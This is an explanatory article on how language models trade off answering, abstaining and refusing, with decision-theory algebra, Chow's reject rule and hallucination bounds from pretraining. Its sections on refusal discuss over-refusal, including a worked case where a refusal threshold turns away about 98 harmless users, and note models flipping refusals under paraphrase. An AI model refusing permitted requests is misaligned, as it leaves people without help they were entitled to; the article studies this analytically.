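# Implicit cost weights in language models: why they answer, abstain or refuse

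## Refusing, abstaining and the costs behind the choice

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which are programs that generate text. They answer most of what people ask, but sometimes they decline, saying something like "I don't know" or "I can't help with that". An implicit cost weight describes where a model draws the line between answering and declining. It is the relative cost of wrongly answering and wrongly declining that would make the model's observed choices the best ones available. Developers seldom write such costs down as numbers, and the model need not contain them as numbers either.

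One question in SimpleQA, a difficult set of roughly 4,000 factual questions, is who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award, an engineering prize, in 2010. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) give it as a sample in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. A model can give the right answer, Sugeno, give a wrong one (their multiple-choice version offers Linus Pauling), or say that it doesn't know. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) sorts responses to questions with a single right answer into the same three groups: accurate responses, errors and abstentions.

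*Claude's Constitution*, by Askell and Carlsmith, sets out how the company Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. It gives the example of a borderline request, "What common household chemicals can be combined to make a dangerous gas?" A model can answer or refuse, and the uncertainty is about who is asking and what they will do with the answer. The answer's accuracy is hardly in doubt, since the information is easy to find online.

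Abstention is declining to answer because the answer may be wrong, as a model might with the question about the award. Refusal is declining because complying may cause harm or break a rule, as it might with the question about chemicals. The model can make two mistakes on each question. On the award, it can give a wrong name, or it can abstain when it would have given the right one. On the chemicals, it can help someone who goes on to hurt people, which *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) calls harmful compliance, or it can refuse a harmless request, which is over-refusal.

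Factual errors are easier to count than over-refusals. Anyone can check a name against the list of prizewinners, but to count over-refusals, someone has to judge whether each answer would have been harmless, such as telling a stranger about household chemicals.

Researchers use these terms differently. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, uses "abstention" for every kind of declining, including declining harmful requests. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses "refusal" just as broadly. The distinction itself is still common. *Cannot or Should Not?* (von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues, 2024) separates what a model cannot do from what it should not do. The Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), which describes how OpenAI's models should behave, also treats the two problems differently. It calls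 for expressing uncertainty when the model may be wrong, and for refusing or restricting the answer when given certain harmful instructions.

Some cases fall under both headings. Von Recum and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for a graphic image from a model that cannot draw and would not be allowed to draw that image anyway. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) includes the question of when the film *Casino Royale* came out, without specifying which film of that name is meant. Ambiguous questions like this belong with abstention, because a model that picks one of the films may well pick the wrong one.

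A model also has options between answering and declining. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) describe how OpenAI trained a model to choose among a direct answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal that points to alternatives. Askell and Carlsmith favour something similar for the gas question. They would have the model say which products people should not mix at home, and why, but hesitate to give step-by-step instructions. A single ratio between the costs of two mistakes therefore fits the award question better than the gas question.

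### What "implicit" claims

Someone who takes an umbrella whenever the chance of rain is above 25%, and leaves it at home otherwise, behaves as if getting wet were four times as bad as carrying an umbrella. We can infer this ratio from their choices even if they have never compared the two.

One can treat a language model the same way. If it answers factual questions only when it is at least 75% likely to be right, it behaves as if a wrong answer were three times as bad as a right one is good, provided that abstaining counts as zero. For refusals, Askell and Carlsmith suggest imagining 1,000 users who all send the same message, so that the response becomes a policy towards all of them. If one of them would use the answer to do harm, a model that refuses them all behaves as if that harm were at least as bad as leaving the other 999 without help. They hold that some tasks are dangerous enough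 to decline even if only one user in a million could do harm with them, and that others are fine even if most of the people asking mean ill. So harmful compliance can't have a single weight; the weight has to rise with the severity of the harm. The document lists considerations that affect the weight, such as how reversible the harm is and how many people it affects, but it attaches no numbers to them.

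At its weakest, the claim that a model has an implicit cost weight is a convenient description of its behavior. Whenever a model switches from declining to answering as its confidence rises, an observer can note the confidence at which it switches and convert that into a ratio of costs. The ratio doesn't show what happens inside the model. Kumaran and colleagues split the decision into a confidence and a rule for acting on it, and they say that this describes the problem the model solves, not how the network solves it.

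A stronger claim is that the weight is a stable disposition that predicts new choices. If so, a ratio estimated from one batch of questions should hold for the next, and rewording a question without changing its meaning should make little difference. Results on factual questions give this claim some support. Kumaran and colleagues measured the confidence of OpenAI's GPT-4o before abstaining was an option, and that confidence predicted which questions the model later declined.

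The problem is worse for refusals, which can depend on how a request is worded. Yuan and colleagues show two prompts that ask for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic material remotely. OpenAI's o3 model answered in full when the prompt read like an engineering exercise, but refused outright when it opened by asking how to light the material. This is a single pair chosen as an illustration, but *OpenSafeIntent* (2026), a benchmark built from matched versions of the same task, also reports models that switch their behaviour under minor paraphrases. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) points out that the usual over-refusal benchmarks score each prompt separately, so they measure how often a model refuses but not whether a small change of wording would reverse the result.

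The weight a model puts on harm might still be stable, because wording is evidence about intent and a change in wording could raise the model's estimate of the chance of harm without changing the weight. That could explain the pyrotechnics pair. It works less well for paraphrases that leave the intent unchanged, where it requires the model's estimate of harm to be unreliable. The estimate may be unreliable, but then a weight inferred from one phrasing will still predict poorly for another.

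The strongest claim is that the model represents the weight. Some part of the network's internal activity would encode how bad a mistake is, and altering that part would move the switching point without changing confidence. Kumaran and colleagues altered internal activity associated with confidence in Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, and its abstentions rose and fell as they expected. This is evidence that the model uses confidence, but not that it stores a weight, since a model could switch at a particular level of confidence without representing the weight anywhere.

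We need only the middle claim to ask where the cost weights come from. If a disposition is stable enough to predict choices, we can ask which part of training produced it, even if no one ever finds it inside the network.

### The stages of training

Developers usually train a chat model in stages, and each stage adjusts the model towards a different target.

1. Pretraining raises the probability that the model assigns to the actual next token in an enormous body of text.
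2. Fine-tuning on examples raises the probability of model responses that people or other models have written for a set of prompts.
3. Preference tuning makes the response that a judge preferred more likely than the one the judge rejected, either directly or through a reward model, which is a second model trained to predict such judgements.
4. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards raises the average score that the model earns on tasks, such as mathematics or programming, whose answers a program can check.

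The order is a simplification, since developers repeat and mix the later stages. Safety training, for instance, can run through several of them. Yuan and colleagues train first on examples and then with reinforcement learning, where reward models score the responses because no program can verify that a response is harmless.

Only some of these stages have an obvious place to set penalties for wrong or blank answers. Pretraining has none. As OpenAI notes, the text carries no labels that mark statements as true or false, so the training target does not single out false statements for a penalty. When a program checks answers, a developer has to decide how to score wrong and blank ones, even if both get zero. With examples and preferences, the penalties are set less visibly, through the responses that writers supplied and judges preferred.

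### Confidence, calibration and coverage

We cannot infer a model's cost weight from its choices alone. A model that abstains often may give errors a heavy weight, or it may be unsure of most of its answers. Telling these apart requires a measure of confidence, meaning how likely the model takes its answer to be correct. Kumaran and colleagues used two common measures. They read the probability that the model assigned to its chosen option, and in a separate pass they had the model rate its answer on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

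Calibration is the agreement between confidence and the actual share of correct answers. Coverage is the share of questions that a model answers. Suppose a model is 90% confident on 50 questions and 40% confident on another 50. If it is well calibrated, it should get about 45 of the first 50 right and about 20 of the second 50.

| What the model does | Coverage | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
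| Answers everything | 100% | 65 | 35 | 0 |
| Answers only at 90% confidence | 50% | 45 | 5 | 50 |

The cautious policy avoids 30 errors and gives up 20 correct answers. It is better only if the penalty for an error is more than two thirds of the reward for a correct answer.

A second model might get exactly the same questions right but be 90% confident on all of them, which makes it overconfident on half the set. If both models answer only when their confidence is above 75%, the second one answers everything and makes 35 errors. Someone who saw only the totals would conclude that it gives little weight to errors, but both models use the same rule, and the difference comes from the second model's overconfidence.

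Calibration is also different from knowledge. In OpenAI's example, a small model with no knowledge of Māori can answer "I don't know", while a model with some knowledge of it has to estimate how likely each answer is to be correct.

The trade-offs in real models are less tidy than the one in the table. When Kumaran and colleagues gave GPT-4o 1,000 multiple-choice questions and no way to abstain, it got 63.7% right. When they added an option to abstain, coverage dropped to 43.4%, with 30.0% of all questions right and 13.4% wrong. The model lost about 34 percentage points of correct answers and avoided about 23 points of errors. The prompt may account for much of that caution, because it stated that it was better to be safe than sorry and included a false warning that some questions might have no correct option.

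### Three things to trace

A model needs three things to decline questions sensibly. The first is a confidence signal, something that differs between the answers it will get right and the ones it will get wrong. The second is a readiness to decline, so that "I don't know" is a likely response. The third is a relative weighting of different mistakes, which determines how low confidence must fall before declining is the better choice. A model can have some of these without the others. For example, it might have an excellent confidence signal and still never abstain, or it might often say "I don't know" but on the wrong questions. Explaining where cost weights come from therefore requires finding out which stage of training supplies each one.

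Refusal needs the same three things, except that an estimate of harm replaces the confidence signal and the exchange rate is between harmful compliance and over-refusal. Abstention and refusal may partly share a readiness to decline. Son and colleagues compared prompts that a model should decline with near-identical prompts that it should answer, and measured how the internal activity of six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters shifted between them. The shifts for unknowable questions and harmful requests pointed in similar directions, with a peak similarity of 0.70 to 0.79, where 1 would mean the same direction. A simple classifier trained to detect harmful requests also detected unknowable questions with 80 to 86% accuracy. A classifier trained on unknowable questions detected harmful requests with only 58 to 63% accuracy, not far above chance. Itai and colleagues found a related effect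 in a smaller model, where strengthening the internal pattern for one kind of declining changed how often the model declined for other reasons.

Son and colleagues kept only prompts on which all six models behaved as intended, so their result covers clear cases and may not hold for borderline ones. But if the two kinds of declining share some mechanisms, safety training could make a model abstain more on plain factual questions, even if no one decided to penalize factual errors more heavily. The order of training may also matter. When Son and colleagues taught their models to decline harmful requests first and unknowable questions second, general ability and correct answers both fell substantially, whereas the reverse order preserved both.

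## How relative costs set the confidence at which answering pays

The confidence at which answering starts to pay follows from the costs in a few lines of algebra.

Suppose a model has a candidate answer to a factual question, with probability p of being correct. A correct answer is worth V, a wrong one costs L, and abstaining costs C, all measured in the same unit, such as points or dollars.

1. If the model answers, it gains V with probability p and loses L with probability 1 − p, which averages out at pV − (1 − p)L.
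2. If it abstains, it gets −C, whatever the answer would have been.
3. Answering is therefore better when pV − (1 − p)L > −C.
4. Collecting the terms that contain p gives p(V + L) > L − C.
5. Dividing by V + L gives **p > (L − C)/(V + L)**.

The right-hand side is the correctness threshold, t. If a correct answer scores 1 point, a wrong one loses 3 and abstaining scores 0, then t = 0.75. If a model is 80% likely to be right, its expected score from answering is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points, which is more than the 0 from abstaining. At 70%, its expected score is 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2 points, so it should abstain.

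If abstaining loses the model 2 points, perhaps because the user then has to phone a helpline, the threshold drops to (3 − 2)/(1 + 3) = 0.25. A model that is only 30% likely to be right should then answer, because answering loses 1.8 points on average and abstaining loses 2.

If wrong answers and abstentions both have zero cost, the threshold is 0 and guessing is always worthwhile, as in an exam without negative marking. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) proves that when a grader gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for everything else, abstaining is never the best response, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. The proof assumes a finite number of plausible responses, one of which is correct. At least one of them must therefore have some chance of being correct, so giving that response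 has a higher expected score than abstaining, which always scores 0.

The threshold also falls to 0 when abstaining costs as much as a wrong answer or more, because answering is then never worse than abstaining. The threshold is strictly between 0 and 1 only when abstaining is better than a wrong answer and worse than a correct one. Kalai and colleagues point out that OpenAI's Model Spec gives this ranking but no numbers. A model could therefore follow the Spec whether it required 2% or 98% confidence before answering.

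### Chow's rule

The rule is much older than language models. In the 1950s, engineers were building machines to read printed characters. These machines could misread a character or reject it as unreadable. In *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions*, Chow (1957) assigned weights to errors, rejections and correct recognitions, and looked for the policy with the lowest expected cost. His *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) describes the best rejection rule and derives a general relation between the error rate and the rejection rate.

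In its usual form, Chow's rule sets the cost of a correct decision at 0, an error at 1 and a rejection at some c in between. Putting V = 0, L = 1 and C = c into the formula above gives a threshold of 1 − c. If rejecting a character costs a fifth as much as misreading it, the machine should identify a character only when it is more than 80% likely to be right.

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) infers from this that a model can follow the rule without estimating exactly how likely it is to be right, as long as it can determine whether that probability is above the threshold. With c = 0.2, for example, probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision because both are above 0.8.

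Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, addresses the wider problem of making decisions when some mistakes cost more than others. He recommends training a classifier to estimate probabilities without regard to costs, then using those estimates to choose the decision with the lowest expected cost. A developer who followed this advice would have the costs written down and could change them without retraining the classifier.

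Elkan also shows that the mix of training examples can have the same effect as a cost weight. Suppose a classifier sorts answers into right and wrong, and accepts an answer when it puts the probability of "right" above 0.5. Tripling the number of wrong answers in its training data makes it behave as though the threshold were 0.75. The classifier then underestimates the probability that each answer is right, so it accepts only those with a true probability above 0.75. Someone who assembled such a training set for unrelated reasons would have set a cost weight of 3 to 1 without meaning to. However, this result applies to ideal probabilities, and Elkan argues that rebalancing has little effect on some standard learning methods, including decision trees. Training data can therefore carry a cost weight, but whether it does so in language models has to be tested.

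### Why behaviour reveals only a ratio

Multiplying every payoff by 10 doesn't change the threshold. With V = 10, L = 30 and C = 0 instead of V = 1, L = 3 and C = 0, it is 30/40, which is still 0.75. Adding the same amount to every outcome doesn't change it either. If the model gets 5 extra points whatever it does, a correct answer earns 6, a wrong one 2 and abstaining 5, so a correct answer still beats abstaining by 1 point and abstaining still beats a wrong answer by 3.

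These two gaps are all that matters, as a little more algebra shows. Since t = (L − C)/(V + L), it follows that 1 − t = (V + C)/(V + L). Dividing one by the other gives

**t/(1 − t) = (L − C)/(V + C).**

The top of the fraction, L − C, is how much worse a wrong answer is than abstaining. The bottom, V + C, is how much worse abstaining is than a correct answer. The implicit cost weight is this ratio, which compares the two mistakes a model can make on a factual question. A model that switches from abstaining to answering at a confidence of 0.75 has a weight of 3, and one that switches at 0.25 has a weight of 1/3.

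The threshold doesn't determine the individual payoffs. A threshold of 0.75 fits V = 1, L = 3 and C = 0, but it also fits V = 1, L = 7 and C = 1. In the second case, the penalty for an error is more than twice as large, and abstaining also carries a penalty. The model would answer exactly the same questions in both cases, though the difference might matter a great deal to a developer.

Elkan makes the same point about any choice between two options when there are two possible states of the world. There are four costs, but they affect the decision only through one number. Hu (2011), in *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?*, extends the analysis to a classifier that chooses between two classes and can also reject. This adds up to six costs, because each kind of error and each kind of rejection can have its own, but they affect the decisions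 only through two thresholds. Hu considers this redundancy a basic problem for interpreting the costs.

A table of costs can easily be wrong and still lead to the right decisions. Elkan's example is a table published with a dataset of German loan applicants. It lists a cost of 5 for lending to someone who defaults, 1 for turning away someone who would have repaid, and 0 for the two correct decisions. Elkan objects that turning someone away leaves the bank with the same money whether or not they would have repaid, so the two entries for refusing a loan should be equal. Suppose we correct the table so that a repaid loan earns 1, a default loses 5 and a refusal earns nothing. Under both tables, the bank should lend only when the chance of repayment is above 5/6, so its decisions would not reveal the mistake.

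In practice an observer may not be able to determine even the ratio exactly. The model in the earlier example is 90% confident on half its questions and 40% confident on the rest. If it answers the first half and abstains on the second, its threshold lies between 0.4 and 0.9, so its cost weight lies between 2/3 and 9. Only questions with confidence levels between 40% and 90% could narrow that range.

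### Penalties for errors and rewards for abstaining

A developer who wants a model to abstain below 75% confidence can either deduct 3 points for each wrong answer, or give wrong answers 0 and abstentions 0.75 of a point. Kalai and colleagues show that the two schemes create the same incentive. An error penalty of L is equivalent to an abstention reward of t = L/(1 + L), so penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 correspond to rewards of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9.

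The scheme that rewards abstaining gives 1 for a correct answer, t for an abstention and 0 for a wrong answer. Subtracting t from every score leaves 1 − t, 0 and −t. Dividing by 1 − t then gives 1, 0 and −t/(1 − t), which is −L. Shifting and rescaling the scores in this way doesn't change which choice is best.

In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) stop after the subtraction and use those scores directly. The table shows four scoring methods at a threshold of 0.75.

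| Scoring | Correct | Wrong | Abstain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for errors | 1 | −3 | 0 |
| Reward for abstaining | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Terven and colleagues | 0.25 | −0.75 | 0 |
| Chow, with costs as negative scores | 0 | −1 | −0.25 |

In every row, the gap between abstaining and a wrong answer is three times the gap between a correct answer and abstaining.

The schemes also rank whole policies in the same order. On the earlier set of 100 questions, answering everything gave 65 right and 35 wrong, and the cautious policy gave 45 right and 5 wrong. With a penalty of 3 for errors, answering everything scores −40 and the cautious policy scores 30. With a reward of 0.75 for abstaining, the scores are 65 and 82.5. Answering everything is also worse than abstaining on every question, which is easy to see from the negative score under the first scheme but under the second requires comparing 65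 with the 75 a model would score by always abstaining.

This equivalence holds for anything that maximizes its expected score, but a language model may still react differently to two descriptions of the same scheme. Kalai and colleagues mostly used the version that rewards abstaining because they found it easier to understand: if abstaining earns 75% of the credit, it is best to answer when the chance of being right is above 75%.

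### The rule for harmful requests

A similar calculation works for refusals. Let q be the probability that complying with a request would cause harm. Complying with a harmful request costs H, refusing a harmless one costs R, and the two correct decisions cost nothing.

1. Complying costs H with probability q, so its expected cost is qH.
2. Refusing costs R with probability 1 − q, so its expected cost is (1 − q)R.
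3. Refusing is cheaper when (1 − q)R < qH.
4. Adding qR to both sides gives R < q(R + H), so the model should refuse when **q > R/(R + H)**.

If harm costs 100 times as much as a needless refusal, the model should refuse when the probability of harm is above 1/101, or about 1%. Suppose 100 people send requests that each have a 2% chance of leading to harm. On average, complying with all of them costs 2 × 100 = 200, while refusing all of them costs 98 × 1 = 98. The model should therefore refuse, even though this turns away about 98 people with harmless requests.

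So a high number of over-refusals doesn't by itself show that a model is making bad decisions. Given these costs, a model that follows the rule perfectly will refuse many requests that are almost certainly harmless. A critic can still object that H and R are wrong because turning away 98 people matters more than the 100 to 1 ratio implies. Better estimates of harm would resolve this objection only if they separated the two harmful requests from the other 98.

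In a close parallel from Elkan's paper, a bank can be right to block a large card payment that is most likely legitimate. In his example, blocking a fraudulent payment gains the bank $20 because it may prevent further fraud, and blocking a legitimate one loses $20 because it annoys the customer. Approving a fraudulent payment loses the whole amount, and approving a legitimate one earns 2% of it. These figures determine how likely fraud must be before the bank should block a payment.

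| Payment | Cost of wrongly approving (H) | Cost of wrongly blocking (R) | Block when the chance of fraud exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $30 | $20.20 | 40% |
| $100 | $120 | $22 | 15% |
| $1,000 | $1,020 | $40 | 4% |

The H column includes the $20 that the bank forgoes by not blocking the fraud. In general, H measures how much worse complying is than refusing, not the total harm that follows. For requests like the one about household chemicals, if someone who means harm could find the same answer online in a minute, refusing prevents very little, so H is smaller than the total harm.

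Low thresholds also require more precise estimates from the model. With a threshold of 1%, the model should refuse whether the chance of harm is 5% or 50%, but it should answer at 0.5% and refuse at 2%. Telling those last two rates apart would take hundreds of similar requests with known outcomes, and developers seldom learn what users did with an answer. For factual questions with a threshold of 0.75, anyone can check the model's estimates near the threshold by marking a modest number of answers.

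### Where the rule strains

The formula uses the true probability that an answer is correct, but a model has to act on an estimate. Terven and colleagues note that a scoring rule provides an incentive but does not ensure that the model knows its chance of success. Anyone inferring a cost weight from a model's behaviour therefore has to distinguish low confidence from a high weight on wrong answers.

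A single threshold also assumes that every error is equally harmful. Kalai and colleagues contrast a made-up expansion of an acronym, which does little harm, with a wrong weight limit for an elevator. They add that overstating the elevator's limit is worse than some other mistakes, so the harm can depend on the answer as well as the question. The formula still works if each question has its own L. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026) weight errors separately for each question in *UtilityBench* and derive the same threshold with V = 1.

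Penalties that vary between questions cause more trouble for an observer who doesn't know them. If a model applies a penalty of 1 to half its questions and 9 to the other half, its thresholds are 0.5 and 0.9. Provided both halves contain the same range of confidence levels, the model will answer about half of all questions at any confidence between 0.5 and 0.9. An observer looking for the single confidence level at which it abstains half the time would find this whole range instead, and might mistake two exact thresholds for one that the model applies inconsistently.

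Hedged answers are another difficulty because they are neither plain answers nor abstentions. Suppose "I'm not sure, but I think it was Sugeno" scores half a point if it is right and loses half a point if it is wrong, while a plain answer still scores 1 or loses 3. At confidence p, the expected score is p − 0.5 for the hedge and 4p − 3 for the plain answer. Hedging beats abstaining once p exceeds 0.5, and answering plainly beats hedging once p exceeds about 0.83. These two thresholds replace the single threshold of 0.75. An observer who counts hedges as answers will report a threshold of 0.5, and one who counts them as abstentions will report about 0.83, even though the payoffs for plain answers and abstentions have not changed.

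Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this gap and call the division into correct, incorrect and abstaining deliberately simple. A similar problem arises in character recognition. Hu describes a kind of rejection in which the classifier names a few classes it cannot decide between, much as a chatbot might name two possible prizewinners. Partial answers to risky requests complicate the harm rule in the same way, because neither H nor R covers them.

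Finally, the rule makes a sharp switch, and real models don't. Highleyman (1962) notes that Chow's solution is not randomized: for any given input it picks one decision with certainty. Language models usually generate text by sampling, so the same model may answer a question on one attempt and abstain on the next. We can describe this by letting the odds of answering rise smoothly with confidence:

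**odds of answering = exp((p − t)/T)**

Here T is the policy temperature, which measures how gradually the model shifts from abstaining to answering as its confidence rises. The model abstains half the time when p = t, so t is also its implicit threshold. With t = 0.75 and T = 0.1, the model answers 50% of the time at a confidence of 0.75, 73% of the time at 0.85 and 88% of the time at 0.95. As T approaches zero, the curve steepens into Chow's sharp switch.

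The steepness of the curve depends on how large the payoffs are relative to the randomness in the model's choices, so it doesn't reveal their absolute size. The expected gain from answering instead of abstaining is (V + L)(p − t), so doubling all the payoffs doubles the gain at every level of confidence. If the randomness stayed the same, the curve would become twice as steep. But halving the randomness and keeping the original payoffs would produce an identical curve.

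## What pretraining supplies

In pretraining, a model processes a vast corpus of text and, at each point, assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. The log loss, or cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is 0 for a probability of 100%, 0.69 for 50%, and 4.6 for 1%. Training adjusts the network to lower the average loss over the corpus.

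The pretraining loss has no separate term for false statements or abstentions. Suppose the corpus contains 100 requests for someone's date of birth, and 90 of the replies give a date while 10 are "I don't know". If the model gives "I don't know" a probability of a, its average loss for predicting the kind of reply is −0.9 ln(1 − a) − 0.1 ln a. This is lowest when 0.9/(1 − a) = 0.1/a, which gives a = 0.1, the same rate at which the writers said "I don't know".

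But writers can know facts that the model couldn't have learned from the rest of its training data. A family writing an obituary knows the date of birth, even if it appears nowhere else in the corpus. When a question asks for the birth date of an unfamiliar person, the model still puts 90% of its probability on dates, because 90% of replies to such questions contain one. It spreads that 90% over all the plausible dates.

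Suppose the writers abstain 10% of the time, whether the person in question is famous or obscure. A model that samples its replies will then also abstain 10% of the time, whether it is certain of the answer or knows nothing about it. It has no implicit threshold, because it doesn't abstain half the time at any level of confidence. In real text, people probably do say "I don't know" more often about obscure matters, and a model can learn that pattern. It would then abstain more often on more obscure questions, but how much more would depend on what people find obscure.

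### What log loss prices

Log loss does penalize mistakes during pretraining. But the penalty depends only on how much probability the model gave to the text someone actually wrote, so it is the same however the model spread the rest over other text.

Suppose the text gives a birthday as 12 March. One model splits its probability equally between 12 March and 13 March, and another splits it equally between 12 March and "I don't know". Both have a pretraining loss of 0.69 on this example. When we sample replies from them, the first model is wrong half the time and the second is never wrong.

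Log loss can even favour the model that makes far more errors. The table compares a model that matches the same corpus (90% dates and 10% abstentions) with one that almost always abstains. Neither has any information about the person in question, so all 365 dates are equally likely.

| | Matches the corpus | Almost always abstains |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "I don't know" | 10% | 99% |
| Probability of each date | 0.25% | 0.003% |
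| Average log loss | 5.6 | 9.5 |
| Wrong answers | 90% | 1% |

Pretraining would make the cautious model more like the reckless one. If a correct answer earned 1 point and an abstention earned 0, the cautious model would score higher whenever the penalty for an error was more than 1/364 of a point.

If the corpus contains no errors, any probability a model assigns to a falsehood is taken from something true, so log loss discourages falsehoods indirectly. Kalai and colleagues accept that a perfect predictor of an error-free corpus would never generate a falsehood. But no corpus is large enough to produce a perfect predictor, and their main result covers data that are error-free but finite.

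### From recognising errors to making them

The result appeared in *Nature* in 2026, after a preprint in 2025. It rests on the observation that any language model can also be used to classify responses as valid or erroneous. If the model is bad at this classification, it can't be good at generating only valid responses.

1. Take a finite set of plausible responses and divide it into valid responses, V, and errors, E. The corpus contains only valid ones, and "I don't know" counts as valid.
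2. Build a test in which half the examples come from the corpus and half are errors picked at random.
3. Use the language model to take the test. If it gives a response a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, label the response valid. Otherwise label it an error.
4. Compare the share of wrong labels with the share of errors the model makes when it generates text.

Kalai and colleagues prove that

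**generative error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ**

where δ measures miscalibration, in a sense explained below.

The factor of 2 holds for both ways of mislabelling a response. If the classifier accepts an error, the model must generate that error with probability above 1/|E|. The same error has a weight of only 1/(2|E|) in the test, because errors make up half the test. Accepted errors are therefore at least twice as likely in the model's output as in the test.

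Now suppose the classifier rejects valid responses that make up 10% of the corpus. These make up 5% of the test. If the model is calibrated, its own low-probability responses must also add up to about 10% of its output. Very little of that can be valid, since there are few valid responses and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest must be errors, which again gives twice the misclassification rate, minus the two correction terms.

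In the version of the theorem for questions and answers, a question about a birthday has 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and an abstention. The first correction is therefore 2/364, or about 0.5%. If the classifier mislabels 10% of the test and δ is 1%, at least about 18.5% of the model's responses are errors.

The theorem applies whether the classifier fails because of missing facts, an unsuitable model or something else. As an example of an unsuitable model, Kalai and colleagues use a trigram model, which predicts each word from only the two before it. After "She lost it and was completely out of", it can't determine whether "her mind" or "his mind" should follow, because "She" is too far back. If half the prompts begin with "She" and half with "He", it must be wrong at least half the time, however much text it was trained on.

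### Why training keeps the model calibrated

The δ in the theorem concerns the responses to which the model gives a probability above 1/|E|. It is the difference between their share of the model's output and their share of the corpus. If those shares are 70% and 60%, δ is 10%, and the model could lower its log loss by scaling down the probabilities of these responses and scaling up the rest. Kalai and colleagues show that the slope of the loss along this adjustment is exactly δ. Training follows such slopes downhill, so δ should end up small in any network flexible enough to make the adjustment.

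The theorem allows for a model that always says "I don't know" and so makes no errors. If abstentions make up only 10% of the corpus's responses, this model has a δ of 90%, and subtracting δ leaves little or no guaranteed error. The theorem is therefore consistent with OpenAI's statement that hallucinations, its term for plausible falsehoods, are not inevitable, since models can abstain. But to avoid them, a model has to stop matching the corpus, which pretraining discourages.

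This property differs from calibration in the sense of agreement between confidence and the share of correct answers. Suppose a model's confidence in each answer exactly matches the chance that the answer is right, and the model abstains whenever that chance is below 75%. Its confidence is accurate, but it produces "I don't know" far more often than the phrase appears in the corpus, so δ is large. When Kalai and colleagues write that aligned models should be poorly calibrated, they mean that such models should depart from the corpus in this way, not that their confidence should be inaccurate.

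### Facts that appear once

A model can't work out one person's birthday from other people's, so it has to guess any birthday it hasn't seen. Kalai and colleagues conclude that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the pretraining data, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. By contrast, models seldom get the capitals of countries wrong, which appear many times in the data.

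The errors in the proof come from facts that never appear in the training data, not from facts seen once, which the model could have memorized. The proof uses the facts seen once to estimate how many facts are missing, by a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20 of a birdwatcher's 100 sightings are of species she has seen only once, there is roughly a 20% chance that her next sighting will be of a new species. Similarly, if 20% of training examples are the only answered occurrence of their question, roughly 20% of new examples will have an answer the model has never seen.

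The proof assumes that each question has a single correct answer, chosen at random from a set of possible ones. If the corpus never gives that answer, nothing in training can depend on it. We may as well imagine that someone draws the answer after training is over, and then no training method can beat chance. With N training examples, the bound holds with a probability of at least 99%:

**error rate ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ**

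Here s is the share of examples whose question is answered exactly once in the corpus, and |E| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. With 100 million examples, the third term is about 1.5%, so if s is 20% for birthdays, the error rate is at least about 18%, minus any miscalibration. With 10,000 examples, the third term is about 90%, so the bound is useless.

For large datasets, the bound is nearly tight. Kalai and colleagues prove this by constructing a calibrated model whose error rate is close to s. The model memorizes every answer in the corpus. If a question's answer is not in the corpus, the model abstains at the same rate as the corpus responses to that question, and otherwise picks an answer at random.

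This model also shows why adding abstentions to the corpus doesn't remove the pressure to guess. Suppose it has seen the answers to 80 out of 100 questions, and writers abstain 10% of the time, whatever the question. It gets about 72 right and 18 wrong, and abstains on 10. If the developer adds enough "I don't know" replies to raise the writers' rate to 50%, it gets about 40 right and 10 wrong, and abstains on 50. It makes fewer errors, but still gives four correct answers for every wrong one, because it abstains just as often on questions whose answers it has seen as on the rest.

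Abstentions would work much better if writers abstained only on questions whose answers the corpus lacks. The theorem allows this, because the abstention rate can vary by question. If writers always abstained on exactly those questions, the model would learn to do the same. But someone writing a web page doesn't know which facts a future training corpus will lack. A developer can find the gaps by testing the finished model, but by then pretraining is over.

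Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the link between rare facts and errors. They trained very simple models, which predict each token from the one before it, on 10,000 statements about films. Each statement listed an actor, a co-star, a film, its director, its genre and its year. They varied the share of statements that appeared only once by repeating some more than others. As that share rose from 0% to 100%, the share of generated statements that were false rose from about 0% to about 50%.

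The theorem subtracts miscalibration, which rose along with the share of facts seen once, so a rise of only half a point per point is compatible with it. Miao and Kearns also deliberately made models miscalibrated by repeating as little as 5% of the training examples. This cut false statements by up to 40%, which supports the idea that calibration helps errors persist. However, these experiments differ considerably from pretraining a chatbot. The film models are tiny, and the larger networks had already been pretrained before Miao and Kearns fine-tuned them on short biographies.

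The theory also doesn't explain some familiar errors, so rarity in the corpus can't be the only reason base models make things up. Models are notorious for inventing references to books and articles, even though most publications are mentioned several times, for example on authors' web pages and in other people's reference lists. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a network may be a poor way to store titles.

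### Confidence in base models

If base models match their training text as closely as the theory suggests, a model that has seen a date many times should put most of its probability on that date, and a model that has never seen it should spread its probability over many dates. This difference could be used to estimate how confident the model is.

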